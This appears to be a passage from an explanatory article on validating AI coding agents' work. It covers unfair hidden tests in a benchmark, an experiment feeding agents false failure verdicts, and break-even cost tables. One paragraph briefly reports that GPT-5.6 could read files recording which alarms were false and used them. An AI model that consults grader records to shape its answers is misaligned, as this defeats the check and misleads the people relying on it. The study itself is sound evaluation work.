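An agent can also pass an unfair test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's history and expected the hidden tests to check new behaviour. An honest agent without that memory could have fixed the described bug and still failed.

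### Checking the tests before they reject anything

The simplest safeguard is a reference solution that passes every test, like the ones Zhao and colleagues provide. It exposes tests that no solution can pass, but it wouldn't have caught the `get_annotation` test, because the original developers' code defines that function.

Blind attempts, in which a model sees only the request, take more work. Cuadron and Gupta had Claude Opus 4.8 try 14,921 candidate specifications eight times each, about 119,000 attempts in total. GPT-5.6 then tried the ones Opus never solved. A success is good evidence that the request is sufficient, unless the model remembers the answer, as GPT-5.2 did. A failure is only weak evidence that the request is insufficient, because it may just be hard.

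In the finished benchmark, the agents' pass rate was only 0.9 to 3.6 points lower on specifications that neither model had solved blind than on those that at least one had. This suggests that most of the unsolved specifications are fair, although the researchers had rewritten some of them after the blind attempts.

The remaining safeguard is to check that each hidden case follows from the request. Cuadron and Gupta gave each specification and its hidden tests, without the developers' solution, to three models from different families. A specification went into the benchmark only if all three judged the same text sufficient. They accepted 74.6% of the 6,688 specifications at first. For the other 1,699, they reported 8,539 missing details, and two of the models rewrote each text until all three accepted it, except for 62 specifications that remained in dispute and that the researchers discarded.

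These checks still missed some unfair tests. In 14 chains, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. The test assumed that an earlier feature worked the way the developers had built it, which the specification didn't require. The researchers found these chains only after running the agents, and removed them. Faulty tests may still account for about one failure in six. No person has reviewed the specifications yet, and the models that wrote and approved them had all seen the tests.

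The owner can do a small version of this audit by copying, next to each hidden test, the sentence in the request that implies its answer. The $88 refund test has such a sentence, because the request says the customer gets back what they paid. The rounding test has none, so the owner should add the rounding rule to the request or delete the test.

### What false alarms do to an agent

To measure the effect of false rejections, Cuadron and Gupta told agents that some correct submissions had failed. They ran GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains, each in a single conversation. Wrong submissions always got a "verification failed" message, and correct ones got it at random, at a set rate. The agent then had one repair round. The table shows the share of chains completed.

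| Verdicts the agent received | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| All accurate | 60% | 64% |
| 10% of correct work rejected | 58% | 64% |
| 20% rejected | 54% | 58% |
| 30% rejected | 46% | 61% |
| 40% rejected | 49% | 53% |
| 50% rejected | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from having a validator. These figures are rough because each setting had only 100 chains. The 95% interval for the 2-point loss runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 5.

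When a false alarm sent correct work back for repair, the agents resubmitted it unchanged only about 1% of the time. In about 97% of these rounds, they changed something and the work still passed. This may be partly because the repair message was an instruction to fix the project, with no option to disagree. In an earlier run, GPT-5.6 could sometimes read the files that recorded which alarms were false, and it then left its work unchanged more often.

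Needless repairs cost money even when they do no harm. At the 50% setting, they accounted for about a third of all model calls.

False alarms also do more harm when the agent no longer has the conversation in which it built the work. In partial results from chains where every repair began in a new conversation, a false alarm led the agent to break a passing test 3.5–11.4% of the time, compared with under 2% in a single conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of chains with no verdicts, 76% with accurate ones and 67% when half of its correct work was rejected. GPT-5.6 completed 41% when one in ten of its correct submissions was rejected, compared with 49% with no verdicts. That difference could be due to chance, but it means we can't assume an unreliable validator is better than none.

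An unfair test probably does more harm than the experiment suggests, because the experiment's alarms were random and accurate tests still determined whether the repaired work passed. A test that wrongly requires a confirmation email will keep failing the repaired checkout until the agent happens to add the email or somebody corrects the test.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose 5% of the agent's completion claims are wrong. Validation catches 80% of the wrong work and falsely rejects 10% of the correct work. Each run costs $2, and each rejection costs $10, which is about ten minutes of triage by someone paid $60 an hour. These numbers are invented. The expected cost per task, in dollars, is

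$$2 + 10 \times (0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10) = 3.35$$

Validation costs $3.35 per task and stops 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 errors per task, so it costs $3.35 / 0.04, or about $84, for each error it stops. It pays if an error that reaches customers costs more than that. The faulty refund loses $22 each time somebody returns a discounted jacket, so validation pays if the error would affect at least four returns.

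Changing only the share of claims that are wrong gives the following results.

| Claims that are wrong | Cost per task | Break-even cost of an error | Rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.07 | $384 | 93% |
| 5% | $3.35 | $84 | 70% |
| 10% | $3.70 | $46 | 53% |
| 20% | $4.40 | $28 | 33% |

Validation is therefore worth more when the agent is less reliable. The last column shows that if only 1% of claims are wrong, 93% of rejections are false, and whoever handles them may reasonably start to ignore them. As agents improve, the tests have to reject correct work less often for a rejection to remain useful evidence of an error.

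The example leaves out the cost of writing the tests. If the owner spends $20 worth of time on scenarios for a single task, the break-even point rises from $84 to $584. If the same scenarios serve ten tasks, it rises only to $134, although each reuse may reveal a little more about them. The example also assumes that every correctly rejected error gets fixed for the $10. That is optimistic unless a person steps in, because the agent has a low repair rate when it is told only that it "failed".

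### Which tasks to validate

The owner could validate every task, a random sample, or only the tasks that later work depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with the error and validation rates above. Other features depend on 300 of them, so an error in any of those costs $200. An error in any of the other 700 costs $50.

| Policy | Validation | Errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
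| Validate nothing | $0 | $4,750 | $4,750 |
| Validate a random 10% | $335 | $4,370 | $4,705 |
| Validate everything | $3,350 | $950 | $4,300 |
| Validate the 300 important tasks | $1,005 | $2,350 | $3,355 |

Validating only the 300 important tasks is cheapest because an error costs $200 on those tasks and $50 on the others, and the break-even point is $84. If every error cost $200, validating every task would be cheapest.

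Checking a random sample of tasks saves little by itself, but the owner needs it to estimate how often the agent is wrong, which the rest of the calculation depends on. A sample of 100 tasks would turn up about four errors. That is enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 20% one, but not from a 3% one. Somebody also has to review the rejections, since most would be false.

Cuadron and Gupta recommend checking a piece of work before building on it, because a hidden mistake makes the next request more likely to fail. Suppose an unnoticed error adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate of each of the next five tasks, and every failure costs the same. The original error then costs 1.5 times as much in total, and the break-even point falls from $84 to $56. Cuadron and Gupta measured an increase of 9 to 19 points for the next request, so 10 points is near the low end, but extending it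 to five tasks is a guess.

It is harder to tell which work later tasks will build on. In BOBA-Bench, for 98% of later requests, the developers touched a file they had also touched for an earlier request. By a stricter definition, 73% of later requests used a function, class or module introduced for an earlier request, but only 29% used one introduced for the request immediately before. An owner who looks only one task ahead would miss many of these connections.

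A mistake can also affect later requests that have no obvious connection to it. Even when the next request didn't touch the code of the missed one, three models failed it 14 to 26 points more often than when they started from the developers' code. The samples are small and the intervals wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But in a project where most tasks share code, the owner would do better to run the automated tests, which take little effort, after every task. Human triage and newly written scenarios can be saved for work that other features depend on, such as the order record, which the refund, the receipt and the accounts will all read from.
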